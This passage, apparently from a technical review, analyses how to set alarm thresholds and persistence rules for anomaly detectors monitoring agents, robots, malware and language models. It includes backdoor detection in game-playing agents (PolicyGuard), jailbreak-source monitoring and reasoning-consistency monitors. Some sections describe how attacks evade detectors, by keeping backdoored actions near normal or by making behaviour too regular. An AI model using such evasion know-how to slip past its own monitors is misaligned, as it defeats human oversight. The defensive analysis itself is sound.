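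Five of the anomalies alter recorded observations by adding noise, setting readings to zero, shuffling readings over time, suddenly shifting their distribution, or delaying them by up to ten steps. The other four act on the live simulation. One makes an engine command stick, and another exaggerates every change in the spacecraft's state. A third exaggerates changes only when the agent fires the main engine, and the last increases the exaggeration gradually over 200 steps.

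Mittag and colleagues compared each anomalous score with the score at the same step of a fault-free run that started from the same random seed, because comparing scores before and after step 166 would confuse the effect of the anomaly with the effect of time. To measure the effect of time alone, they also computed the AUC for how well each detector's scores separate late from early steps in fault-free runs. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores have no trend.

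| What the detector scores | AUC, late against early steps of normal runs | Mean AUC, anomalous against normal at the same step | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence of nearby trajectories | 0.812 | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.675 | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 0.669 | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Distance from the mean state | 0.661 | 0.649 | 108.9 |
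| Statistics of recent time windows | 0.642 | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Cumulative sum of deviations | 0.637 | 0.495 | 145.5 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.457 | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Estimated density of the state | 0.376 | 0.730 | 163.1 |

Six of the eight detectors gave higher scores late in a normal run, and the density detector clearly did the opposite. This trend accounted for nearly all of the trajectory-divergence detector's apparent skill, since its mean AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.539 when the comparison accounted for timing. The prediction-error detector's mean AUC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

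The averages don't show how much detection varied between anomalies. At least one detector reached an AUC of 0.998 or more for added noise, zeroed readings and shuffled readings, but none exceeded 0.697 for delayed observations or 0.636 for the anomaly tied to the main engine. Severity also mattered. For the exaggerated state changes, the prediction-error detector's AUC rose from 0.608 at the mildest setting tested to 0.927 at the strongest.

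For most detectors, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at a high percentile of normal step scores. Their published result files include the alarm rates on fault-free runs, but the paper's tables give false-positive rates only at thresholds that catch 95% of anomalous steps. The detection delays are therefore hard to interpret from the tables alone, because frequent alarms shorten them. A detector that flagged 1% of steps at random would have a mean delay of about 96 steps, shorter than seven of the eight detectors' mean delays.

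### Thresholds that follow the course of a run

The simplest way to handle a predictable trend is to skip the part of the run that causes it, as AD3 does with the first 400 steps of Pong. The team must then leave the same steps out of the calibration maxima, or a harmless spike at the start of each run will set the threshold for the whole run. But an attack can't raise an alarm during the skipped steps, and one that ends within them may go undetected.

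Another option is to give every step its own threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the calibration scores at that step. This accounts for any trend in the scores across steps, but the chance of a false alarm again grows with the length of the run, because a run of 500 steps has 500 separate 1% chances of one.

A band calibrated over whole score curves avoids both problems. The formulas in *Foresight* (2026), a paper on robot failures, show how it works. Let s_t be the score at step t, μ_t the mean score of successful runs at that step, and σ_t a measure of how much those runs vary there. Each calibration run gets one number, its largest rescaled deviation:

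D = the maximum over all t of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t.

If q is the (1 − α) percentile of these numbers, the threshold at step t is μ_t + qσ_t. A run exceeds the threshold at some step exactly when its D is above q, so this is again calibration on run maxima, applied to rescaled scores. Suppose q is 3, and a robot arm's scores average 0.20 with a spread of 0.05 while it is moving and 0.50 with a spread of 0.10 while it is grasping. The threshold is then 0.35 during movement and 0.80 during grasping. A constant threshold would have to be near 0.80, so a score of 0.60 during movement would not raise an alarm.

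The mean and spread should come from different runs than q. The formulas in *Foresight* use the same runs for the mean and the deviations, which makes the calibration runs look slightly more typical than new runs will. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead split the calibration runs into two groups. A poor estimate of the mean or spread then makes the band less efficient but doesn't break the false-alarm guarantee.

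Bands also require a way to align runs of different lengths. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) extends shorter runs by repeating their last score. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) considers three options: matching runs by step number, matching them by fraction completed, or dividing them into a fixed number of stages. The last two depend on the run's final length. For language-model agents, *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats that length as unavailable during the run, so an operator would have to estimate it. *VLA-FAIL* keeps a constant threshold because its runs vary in length.

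### FAIL-Detect and SAFE on robots

In both systems, a false alarm is an alarm on a run in which the robot succeeds. FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues, learns its score only from successful behaviour, so it is an anomaly detector in the strict sense. They tested it on four simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a towel and cleaning up a spill), with a target false-alarm rate of 5% throughout.

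In simulation, they calibrated the band on 747 to 989 successful runs for one type of robot policy and on 97 to 124 for a slower type. On the real robots, they had only 12 to 23 runs to compute q. The order-statistic rule needs at least 19 runs for a 5% target, and five of the eight real-robot settings had fewer. With 12 runs, the lowest rate it can support is 7.7%. This fits their finding that changing the target between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real robots, which they also attribute to the small number of runs.

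Xu and colleagues chart the false-alarm rates but don't print the values. They report that when they crumpled the towel or replaced it with one of a new colour, a band from the original conditions sometimes flagged nearly all the successful runs. They add that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

They also replaced the constant threshold of an earlier detector, STAC, with a band. STAC measures how much a robot's successive action plans disagree.

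| Simulated task, original conditions | Average steps to complete the task | Mean detection time, constant threshold | Mean detection time, band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Transport | 469 | 655 | 313 |
| Toolhang | 480 | 662 | 295 |
| Can | 116 | 384 | 306 |

With the constant threshold, the average alarm came after the robot would normally have finished. One likely reason is that STAC applies this threshold to a running total, which is always lower early in a run. The band also raised alarms sooner in the four settings with a shifted camera. But the comparison doesn't show that the band was better overall, because the accuracy measure improved in only five of the eight settings. The formula for detection time also isn't restricted to failed runs, so early false alarms could shorten the average.

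The SAFE detector learns from both successful and failed runs. One version adds a positive number to its score at every step, so the score can only rise and a constant threshold would tend to flag long runs. Gu and colleagues therefore use a band that varies over time. On their ten-task simulator benchmark, they set aside about 140 runs of seven tasks for validation and calibrated the band on the successful ones. At the overall success rates of the three robot models, that would be roughly 75 to 120 runs. They had already used these runs to choose the detector's settings, which may make the threshold slightly too low.

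Gu and colleagues then tested on the remaining three tasks. Across five combinations of robot model and benchmark, the false-alarm rate was close to the target in two and above it in the other three. They explain that runs of new tasks are not exchangeable with runs of familiar ones, and I agree that this, rather than a failure of the method, accounts for the result. A 5% target is therefore a poor guide to the false-alarm rate on tasks missing from the calibration set.

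SAFE often detected failures early. With one robot model and a target of 15%, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. People who watched the recordings generally saw the problem later. A warm-up period would have delayed all of those first-step alarms.

### Several detectors on the same run

False alarms also add up across detectors. Liu and colleagues run two detectors, one for the robot's current state and one for the predicted result of its next actions. They calibrate each one separately and raise an alarm when either score reaches its threshold. If each detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, the combined rate can be as high as 10%.

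The false-alarm rates aren't reported, but they can be calculated from the reported accuracy and timing measures. The figures are averages over five target false-alarm rates from 5% to 25%, with a mean target of 15%. With the robot model OpenVLA, the two detectors had false-alarm rates of about 21% and 23%, and the combination had 27%. In exchange, the combination raised alarms earlier, on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 45% and 41% for the separate detectors. With another model, π0, the separate rates were about 3% each and the combined rate was 4.5%, far below the average target.

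A team can keep the combined false-alarm rate within its target by setting each detector's target to half of it. Alternatively, the team can rescale the two scores to a common range, take the higher one at each step, and calibrate a threshold on the maximum of this combined score in each run. The second method leaves less of the permitted false-alarm rate unused when the two detectors tend to raise false alarms on the same runs.

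## What does changing the percentile do to detection and false alarms?

Raising the percentile lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. How much the detection rate falls depends on how far the attack moves the scores.

In a simple model, the scores of unattacked steps follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and an attack adds 2 to every score. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the unattacked scores is 1.64. An attacked step exceeds it when the random part of its score is above −0.36, which happens 64% of the time. Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile (2.33) lowers the detection rate per step to 37%, and raising it to the 99.9th percentile (3.09) lowers the rate to 14%.

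| Attack adds | AUC | Detected at the 90th percentile | 95th | 99th | 99.9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 39% | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 76% | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 96% | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99.7% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The false-alarm rate at the 99th percentile is 1% in every row, but detection there runs from 9% to 95% depending on the attack.

The scores of normal and attacked steps overlap, so no percentile separates them completely. When the attack adds 2 to the score, catching 95% of attacked steps requires a threshold of 0.36, which 36% of normal steps also exceed. No percentile gives 95% detection with 1% false alarms unless the attack adds at least 3.97. A team that needs both has to change the score so that attacks raise it more or it varies less on normal runs. For instance, halving the spread of the normal scores lowers their 99th percentile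 to 1.16 and raises detection at that percentile from 37% to 80%.

Within the overlap, the higher the threshold starts, the more detection improves for a given rise in the false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold slightly from the 95th percentile raises the detection rate by 3.6 percentage points for each percentage point added to the false alarm rate. The gain is 14 points from the 99th percentile and about 65 from the 99.9th. But normal steps usually far outnumber attacked ones, so a small rise in the false alarm rate can still mean many false alarms. If one step in a thousand is under attack, lowering the threshold slightly from the 99.9th percentile flags about 15 more normal steps for every additional attacked step.

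Image classifiers showed the same trade-off. Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, set their threshold at a percentile of the scores of 200 normal images and tried five percentiles. Low percentiles caught more of the weak attacks, which use smaller perturbations, but rejected more normal images. At the 98th percentile, detection of weak attacks fell sharply. They chose the 95th, which lowered the share of normal images both accepted and classified correctly from 59% to 56%, as expected from rejecting one image in twenty.

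Moitra and colleagues report these results as AUC scores that change with the percentile, which a true AUC can't do. Their figures fit a different quantity, the average of the detection rate and the share of normal images accepted at one threshold. At the 95th percentile this average can't exceed 0.975, which rounds to their best scores of 0.98. For an attack that the detector missed completely, the score is 0.5. This would also explain why low percentiles gave worse scores on strong attacks, because the detector was already catching those attacks and lowering the percentile only added false alarms.

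### AD3 on three Atari games

The best percentile can vary widely between agents that use the same kind of score, as it does with AD3, the 2021 detector by Tekgul and colleagues. AD3 relies on the fact that a trained agent's actions tend to follow one another in much the same pattern from game to game, and that an attack disturbs this pattern.

The procedure is as follows:

1. The agent plays 12 normal games, from which AD3 learns this pattern.
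2. The agent plays another 24 normal games. At every step after a warm-up period, AD3 computes how far the game so far diverges from the learned pattern.
3. AD3 pools all the divergences from the 24 games and takes a percentile of them as the threshold.
4. In deployment, AD3 updates the current game's pattern after each action and raises an alarm if the divergence stays high enough over a window of steps.

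Tekgul and colleagues used grid search to choose the percentile, the persistence rule, the warm-up and the window length, trying combinations of values and keeping the best. They ran a separate search for each of nine agents, which were trained with three algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) on each of three games. They then tested AD3 against five attacks. FGSM computes a new perturbation for every state. OSFW computes one from the opening states of each game and reuses it. The other three (OSFW(U), UAP-S and UAP-O) prepare a perturbation before the game starts.

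| Game and agent | Percentile | Window share | Steps skipped | Results short of perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, all three agents | 100 | 0.9 | 400 | none |
| Freeway, DQN | 95 | 0.8 | 400 | recall 0.8 for FGSM |
| Freeway, A2C | 100 | 1.0 | 400 | none |
| Freeway, PPO | 90 | 0.9 | 200 | recall 0.5 for OSFW and 0.6 for OSFW(U) |
| Breakout, DQN | 97 | 0.6 | 60 | precision 0.7 for four attacks; precision and recall both 0.2 for OSFW(U) |
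| Breakout, A2C | 100 | 0.8 | 60 | recall 0.8 for UAP-S |
| Breakout, PPO | 97 | 0.8 | 60 | precision 0.8 for most attacks |

The window was 200 steps in Pong and Freeway and 40 for the DQN and A2C agents in Breakout.

The "window share" column depends on how one reads the persistence rule. According to the paper, AD3 raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold "by r% or more" during the window. Taken literally, r is a margin above the threshold, but its values lie between 0.6 and 1.0, which makes much more sense as a share of the window. If 1.0 meant a 100% margin, the Freeway A2C agent's divergence would have to reach twice the highest value seen in any normal game. A 1% margin would hardly matter. The two readings give different detectors, so anyone who reimplements AD3 should still confirm the rule in the published code.

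In Pong, the best threshold was the 100th percentile, the highest divergence in any of the 24 calibration games. This is the only percentile at which pooling all the steps gives the same threshold as taking each game's maximum, so the rank argument applies. A new normal game has at most a 1/25 chance of ever exceeding the threshold, and AD3's persistence rule can only lower the false-alarm rate further. The strict threshold did not reduce detection, presumably because the attacks pushed the divergence far above the normal range.

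Below the 100th percentile, the pooled threshold is a poor guide to false alarms per game. For the PPO agent in Freeway, 10% of the calibration steps exceed the threshold by construction. If those steps came in brief bursts spread over all 24 games, the persistence rule would ignore them, but if they filled two whole games, both would raise false alarms.

In some attacked Freeway games, the perturbation changed only 20% to 30% of the agent's actions, so the action pattern stayed close to normal. The grid search selected the lowest percentile in the table for this game, but AD3 still missed half of the OSFW attacks on the PPO agent. These misses may matter less than the recall suggests. Tekgul and colleagues note that this agent's average score remained high under OSFW(U).

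In Breakout, divergence is high at the start of every game, whether or not the game is attacked. AD3 can skip the first 400 steps in Pong, but an attacked game of Breakout can end after 112. Skipping 60 steps leaves as few as 52 for a 40-step window, and the divergence in normal games still hasn't settled by then. The resulting false alarms bring precision down to 0.7. Changing the percentile can't separate early play from attacked play if both produce the same scores.

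### Tuning on attacks that are already known

The grid search kept the settings with the best F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so computing it requires attacked games as well as normal ones. In effect, Tekgul and colleagues chose each agent's threshold knowing how the attacks affected that agent. An operator with only normal runs can't repeat this procedure. The results therefore show roughly how well AD3 can perform when its settings suit the attack, but they are a poor guide to its performance against untested attacks.

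F1 also depends on the mix of normal and attacked data. In the model where an attack adds 2, the threshold with the best F1 is at about the 80th percentile if half the steps are under attack, and at about the 99.3rd if one step in a hundred is. A team that tunes on a balanced test set and then deploys where attacks are rare will set its threshold far too low.

The paper doesn't say whether the games used in the grid search were separate from those used for the final results. If they were the same, the reported detection rate could be too high, because there were only ten games per setting. Suppose that 20 combinations of settings each have a true detection rate of 80%. Each would have an 11% chance of catching all ten attacked games, and if their results were independent, there would be a 90% chance that at least one did. Combinations tried on the same games tend to succeed and fail together,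 so the real effect would be smaller, but choosing the best one would still tend to overstate detection.

Even without any such selection, ten games are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Perfect recall on ten attacked games is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, just as ten normal games without an alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. The recall of 0.5 in Freeway has a 95% interval from 19% to 81%.

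The Breakout results for the PPO agent show this noise directly. The detector settings were the same for all the attacks and recall was perfect against both FGSM and OSFW, but precision was 1.0 against FGSM and 0.8 against OSFW. This means that some normal games raised false alarms in the OSFW test and none did in the FGSM test, so either the normal games differed between the two tests or the detector had learned from different games. If each test used ten normal and ten attacked games, chance alone changed the number of false alarms from zero to two or three.

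Tekgul and colleagues also tuned a rival detector, Visual Foresight, which compares the agent's choices on real and predicted frames. They set its threshold to 0.01 to get the highest detection rate and the best recovery. It still failed against OSFW and OSFW(U) in Pong. In Freeway, it lowered the agent's average score from 34 to 32 when there was no attack, probably because false alarms led it to replace good actions with worse ones.

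A threshold taken from test data can legitimately be used to compare detectors at the same false-alarm rate. *NormDetect* (2026), a paper on recognising machine-written web text, compares its detector with the older Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21 of 7,521 human-written documents, 2.8 times the rate it was calibrated for, so its recall benefited from a threshold that was too low. When the new detector's threshold was adjusted so that it also flagged 21 human-written documents, it recalled 61.2% of the machine-written texts, against 60.3% for Fast-DetectGPT, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The paper labels this comparison a diagnostic and does not claim that either detector could operate at that threshold.

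### PolicyGuard's single operating point

PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang's 2026 backdoor detector, fits a Gaussian process to 20,000 runs of up to 200 steps. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction, and the variance grows with distance from the data the model was fitted to. PolicyGuard uses the variance at each step as the anomaly score, so less familiar steps score higher.

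The model needs a complete run, which doesn't exist while the agent is still playing. PolicyGuard therefore joins the run so far to the endings of recorded normal runs, computes the variance at the current step for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results. Performance levelled off with about 64 recorded runs.

PolicyGuard's AUC against the standard backdoor attacks ranged from 0.766 to 0.896 across seven games. STRIP, an older defence that needs the agent's action probabilities, did better on the three Atari games (0.879 to 0.917). Against the version of the attack that switches to a separate losing policy, STRIP performed at chance level, while PolicyGuard scored between 0.827 and 0.904 across the seven games.

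The paper reports performance at an actual threshold only for its test against one recent attack. In that test, recall was 0.753 in Pong, with a false-positive rate of 0.101 per step, and 0.796 in Breakout, with a rate of 0.097. The main text doesn't explain how the thresholds were chosen.

The AUC for the same Pong test was 0.843, which limits the possible recall at other thresholds if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that each further reduction of the threshold adds less recall per additional false alarm. The curve must pass through the reported point and enclose that area, so recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% per step must lie between roughly 7% and 40%. Raising the threshold to cut false alarms to a tenth of the reported rate would therefore lose about half of the detections or more.

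Lowering it wouldn't help much either. About a quarter of the attacked steps score below the reported threshold, and by the same arithmetic, PolicyGuard ranks them against the remaining normal steps with an AUC of at most 0.58, close to guessing. The Breakout result is almost identical. Most attacked steps apparently stand out, but a smaller group looks normal, and no threshold will recover that group.

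The test is demanding because it measures early detection. Guo and Huang kept only the first four steps after a trigger because a backdoored agent needed at least seven bad steps in a row to lose an Atari game, and at least ten to lose a simulated two-player contest. An alarm within those four steps would leave time to intervene.

An attacker may also try to evade detection by keeping the variance below the threshold. In two of the two-player games, the attacker kept the malicious actions close to normal ones, so that their variance matched the typical normal value of about 0.035. Training failed to implant this backdoor until the attacker had manipulated more than 40% of the training data. Above that level the backdoor worked, but the agent played noticeably worse when the trigger was absent, and the variance rose well above normal. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one strategy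 in two games.

The theory behind PolicyGuard fits the earlier point about overlap. As the number of normal runs grows, the variance at normal steps shrinks towards zero, which narrows the distribution of scores at those steps and lowers the threshold at any given percentile. The proof that attacked steps score higher on average is limited by its assumption that those steps lie further from the familiar ones. An attack made up of familiar actions at the wrong moment could violate that assumption.

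### When the 99th percentile doesn't mean 1%

The model assumes that each percentile produces its nominal false-alarm rate. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) tested six percentiles on a malware detector, and none produced its nominal rate. The detector describes each event on a computer with eight fields, such as the program, the user and the time since the last event. A small language model trained on normal activity then measures how surprising each field is.

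| Percentile | Nominal false-alarm rate | Measured rate | Expected with eight independent thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5% | 26.89% | 33.7% |
| 97 | 3% | 16.37% | 21.6% |
| 99 | 1% | 6.92% | 7.7% |
| 99.5 | 0.5% | 3.79% | 3.9% |
| 99.9 | 0.1% | 0.74% | 0.80% |
| 99.95 | 0.05% | 0.37% | 0.40% |

The detector's separate thresholds for its eight fields may explain the false alarm rate. If an event counts as anomalous when any field exceeds its threshold, the fields' false alarm rates nearly add up. The measured rate closely matches the last column at high percentiles. At low percentiles it is smaller, as it would be if several fields of the same event were often unusual together.

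Luo chose the 99.5th percentile to stay under a target of 5% and calls the 99.9th overly conservative. The sweep doesn't include detection rates, so it can't support that judgement. On one recording of the malware, the threshold was 2.6 and half of the malicious events had a surprise above 21.8. The 99.9th percentile would probably have reduced detection only slightly on that recording, and it would have cut false alarms by a factor of five.

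A strict percentile can miss most attacks when they are less distinctive. Luo also tested the language model on ADFA-LD, a public collection of system-call records from Linux machines, with the threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores. It detected 31.6% of the attacks, averaged over six types, at a measured false-positive rate of 1.83%. Detection ranged from 19.7% for one type to 46.8% for another. A different neural network given the same data did equally well on average, which supports the earlier point about overlap, that the data used to compute the score mattered more than the model that computed it.

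A percentile threshold can also miss its intended false-alarm rate because the calibration data cover only one kind of normal behaviour. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports an example involving watermarks that identify which language model wrote a text. A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, and calibrated only on text from an unmarked copy of the model, flagged about 0.9% of such text. For one of the two models tested, it flagged 4.7% of human writing, 4.1% of text from a different model family and 4.5% of text from a harmlessly fine-tuned version. For the other, the figures were 2.9%, 1.8% and 3.2%.

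All of these texts had average scores near zero, but the standard deviation was about 0.9 for the calibration text and 1.0 to 1.3 for the rest. Under a normal distribution, the 99th percentile for a standard deviation of 0.9 is 2.09, and 1.8% to 5.4% of scores from the wider distributions exceed it. This difference in spread accounts for nearly all of the effect. *WoE Wrote It?* corrects for it by computing the 99th percentile separately for each of the four sources and using the highest. This kept the false alarm rate near 1% for every source and reduced detection modestly. For an agent, the sources would be kinds of task, and with a single high threshold the team would not have to identify the task during the run.

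### Attacks that make behaviour too regular

Every threshold so far has been an upper limit, which assumes that attacks raise the score, but some don't. If an attacker freezes the picture from a robot's camera, the next frame becomes perfectly predictable, and a detector that measures prediction error gives the run an unusually low score.

Luo measured a case of this kind, in which the malware was itself a trained agent that imitated ordinary programs. In a test on the infected machine, where the events contained no kinds of values that were new to the language model, the surprise-based part of the detector flagged 0.4% of the malicious events and 2.4% of the normal ones. The malware was less surprising than normal activity, so lowering the percentile would have added false alarms faster than detections.

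Luo detected malware by the regularity of its timing, measured as the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the intervals between a process's actions. Normal activity comes in bursts separated by long pauses, so its coefficient is high (median 2.28). The malware acted more evenly (median 1.30). Luo flags any process with a coefficient below 1.5, which is almost exactly the 5th percentile of normal activity (1.51). This threshold caught all 15 malicious processes and falsely flagged one of 15 normal ones, a scripted shell process. With only 15 normal processes, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 28%.

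A two-sided threshold has an upper and a lower limit and divides the permitted false alarms between them. In the normal-score model, a total false alarm rate of 1% puts the limits at −2.58 and 2.58. The detector then flags 28% of steps in an attack that lowers every score by 2, while the one-sided threshold would flag almost none. For an attack that raises every score by 2, the detection rate drops from 37% to 28% per step. Because each limit has a target of 0.5%, guaranteeing a total of 1% per run requires at least 199 calibration runs instead of 99.

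Some scores, such as AD3's divergence, don't need the second limit. AD3's divergence measures distance from the normal action pattern, so it rises both when an agent acts erratically and when it repeats one action far too often. Prediction error and surprise don't reliably rise in both cases.

An upper and a lower limit on individual scores can also fail if the attack only reduces variation. If attacked scores keep the normal mean of 0 but their standard deviation shrinks to 0.2, they all fall well between the limits. The malware's individual timing intervals didn't have to be unusual either. Only the coefficient of variation, computed over many intervals, showed that they were too similar, so a team worried about this kind of attack has to calibrate a threshold on a measure of spread.

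## What does requiring the alarm to persist gain and lose?

The strictest kind of persistence rule requires L consecutive scores above the threshold before an alarm, and one low score resets the count. A k-of-w rule requires k scores above the threshold among the last w steps, so it tolerates gaps. AD3 in effect uses a k-of-w rule with k written as a fraction of w. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces the k-of-w form to radar detection in the 1950s and points to similar rules for factory control charts.

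Requiring persistence prevents an isolated high score from raising an alarm, but it also delays alarms and can cause the detector to miss short attacks. How many false alarms it prevents depends on whether scores from normal behavior exceed the threshold one at a time or in bursts.

### The mean wait for L in a row

Suppose that steps are independent and that each normal step is an exceedance with probability p. Let E(L) be the average number of steps until the first L exceedances in a row. The detector must first see L − 1 in a row, which takes E(L − 1) steps on average. The next step then completes the sequence with probability p or resets the count to zero with probability 1 − p. This gives

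E(L) = E(L − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) · E(L),

which rearranges to E(L) = (E(L − 1) + 1)/p. Since E(0) is zero, E(L) is the sum 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^L, or

E(L) = (1 − p^L) / ((1 − p) · p^L).

In *Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k*, Oh, Park and Kim (2022) trace this problem to De Moivre's era. They derive the full distribution of the wait, and its generating function gives the same mean.

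| Exceedances in a row | Mean steps to a false alarm, p = 10% | p = 5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 420 | 10,100 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 8,420 | about 1 million |
| 5 | 111,110 | about 3.4 million | about 10 billion |

Tolerating gaps between exceedances speeds up detection but makes false alarms more frequent. At p = 5%, a rule of three exceedances in the last five steps gives a false alarm after about 1,610 steps on average, compared with 8,420 for three in a row. If normal scores follow a standard normal distribution and an attack adds 2 to each of them, three of five detects the attack after 5.0 steps on average at the same threshold, compared with 7.9 for three in a row. If the team raises the threshold for three of five until its mean time to false alarm is also 8,420 steps, that rule still detects the attack faster, in about 6.5 steps.

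### What bursts do to the formula

The figure of 3.4 million steps holds only if exceedances are independent. If each exceedance is instead followed by another with probability 0.8, and 5% of normal steps are still exceedances overall, exceedances come in bursts averaging five steps, with a new burst about every 100 steps. A burst reaches five steps with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. With L = 5, the detector then gives a false alarm about every 244 steps, nearly 14,000 times as often as under independence.

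Increasing L still reduces false alarms, but slowly. Each extra step multiplies the time between false alarms by 1.25, compared with about 20 if the steps were independent. The team would need L = 22 to get one false alarm per 10,000 steps.

A factory example shows how far off a calculation that assumes independent samples can be. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) calculates that a control chart should give a false alarm about every 370 samples, or 12 hours of production, if one sample mean outside the limits is enough, and about every 137,000 samples, or 229 days, if two in a row are required. Yet both rules raised alarms on both days of production that the paper examines. The process may have gone wrong on those days, but the paper also notes that control charts would have stopped production far more often than the factory's own rules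 did.

A weaker bound holds for any kind of dependence. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that if the alarm condition holds with probability at most α at each normal step, the mean time to false alarm is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2. In the worst case, the first alarm is equally likely at each of the first 1/α steps, so it comes on average about halfway through them. In the burst example, the condition "the last five steps were all exceedances" holds on about 2% of normal steps, which guarantees a mean of at least 25 steps. The true mean is ten times as long, so the bound is valid but loose. To use it, a team has to measure how often the full condition holds on normal steps, because p^L would greatly underestimate that rate.

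Bursts also make it unclear what counts as one false alarm. Oh and colleagues give the example sequence 011111000111. Two successes in a row occur three times if the count restarts after each pair, six times if pairs may overlap, and twice if each unbroken stretch of successes counts once. An operator who gets one call per burst cares about the last number.

### Calibrating the rule on whole runs

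A team can avoid modelling the bursts by calibrating the persistence rule on run maxima. At each step, it takes the lowest of the last L scores, which is above the threshold exactly when all L scores are. The maximum of these values over a run is the highest level that the run sustained for L steps. The team computes this maximum for each calibration run and sets the threshold with the usual order-statistic rule. For a k-of-w rule, it uses the k-th highest of the last w scores instead of the lowest of the last L.

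The ten-step example run from the first section shows why requiring persistence allows a lower threshold. Its five normal scores were 0.21, 0.34, 0.72, 0.30 and 0.26. A detector that raises an alarm at the first exceedance needs a threshold of at least 0.72 to avoid a false alarm on these scores. If the rule requires three exceedances in the last four steps, a threshold of 0.30 is enough, because only the scores at steps 2 and 3 exceed it.

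### Choosing the threshold and L together

A fair comparison of persistence rules gives each rule its own threshold, set so that all the rules have the same false-alarm rate. In the following table, steps are independent, scores without an attack follow a standard normal distribution, and every rule has a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 steps. The last four columns give the average number of attacked steps up to and including the alarm.

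| Exceedances in a row | Percentile of the threshold | Attack adds 1 | Adds 2 | Adds 3 | Adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 55 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 31 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 25 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73.3 | 22 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Requiring the alarm to persist speeds up the detection of weak attacks because it permits a much lower threshold. Against strong attacks it only adds delay, since a rule with L = 3 can't respond in fewer than three steps. L = 2 is a good compromise here, although dependence between steps would change all of these numbers.

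Adding persistence while keeping the old threshold is a mistake. At the 95th percentile with L = 5, an attack that adds 2 takes 23 steps to detect, and one that adds 1 takes about 1,150. The mean time to false alarm is 3.4 million steps, far longer than most operators need.

Qian and colleagues measured this trade-off on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce harmful output. Their detector, Persist-3, monitors a stream of prompts from known attack methods, which count as normal behaviour, and tries to detect a switch to an unfamiliar method. It compares the target model's internal activations with those for each known method, averages the evidence over ten prompts, and by default raises an alarm when the average exceeds the threshold three times in a row. They tested four values of L and recalibrated the threshold for each, using only known methods.

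| L | Switches to an unfamiliar method detected | Mean delay in prompts, detected switches only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 7.78 |
| 2 | 42.8% | 8.62 |
| 3 | 46.7% | 8.94 |
| 4 | 52.1% | 9.99 |

The threshold fell from 2.54 at L = 2 to 2.23 at L = 4, and this lower threshold produced the extra detections. Qian and colleagues explain that a persistence rule never raises more alarms than a rule requiring only one exceedance at the same threshold, so any threshold that meets the false-alarm limit for L = 1 also meets it for a larger L, and lower thresholds may too.

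The size of the gain is less certain. In a separate comparison that set the threshold differently, a single exceedance detected 37.6% of the switches, so the jump from L = 1 to L = 2 partly reflects how the threshold was set. The confidence intervals for L = 2, 3 and 4 overlap widely. The rise in delay is also hard to interpret, because a rule that detects more of the difficult switches tends to have a longer average delay.

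The score in Persist-3 is already smoothed by averaging over 10 prompts. Three successive averages overlap so much that they cover only 12 prompts. In the paper's bound on false alarms, they count as about 11 independent prompts, not the 30 that three non-overlapping averages would cover. A persistence rule should therefore help less on a smoothed score than the waiting-time formula implies.

Requiring several flagged steps in a row can increase the number of steps flagged before a failure without making the alarm earlier. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) scored each token (a word or part of a word) as a language model wrote its response, and sounded the alarm after 1, 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, a longer requirement lowered the threshold, so the detector flagged more tokens before the failure. But many of these came before the required run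 was complete, and the first alarm came no earlier.

The threshold and window also work together in predicting robot failures. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), combining a separate threshold for each step with a larger window gave the best results on an accuracy measure that rewards early alarms. Those thresholds are lower than ones calibrated on whole runs. However, the combination produced more false alarms than a constant threshold when the robot did its subtasks in an unfamiliar order or at an unfamiliar pace.

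*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor that has no threshold to lower, because it gives only a yes-or-no verdict on whether a driving agent's planned path fits its stated reasoning. The test used 92 moments, 25 of which people had labelled as inconsistent. The counts below follow from the reported precision and recall.

| Rule | Inconsistencies caught, of 25 | False alarms, of 67 |
|---|---|---|
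| One flag | 22 | 16 |
| Two flags in a row | 15 | 2 |
| Three flags in a row | 11 | 2 |

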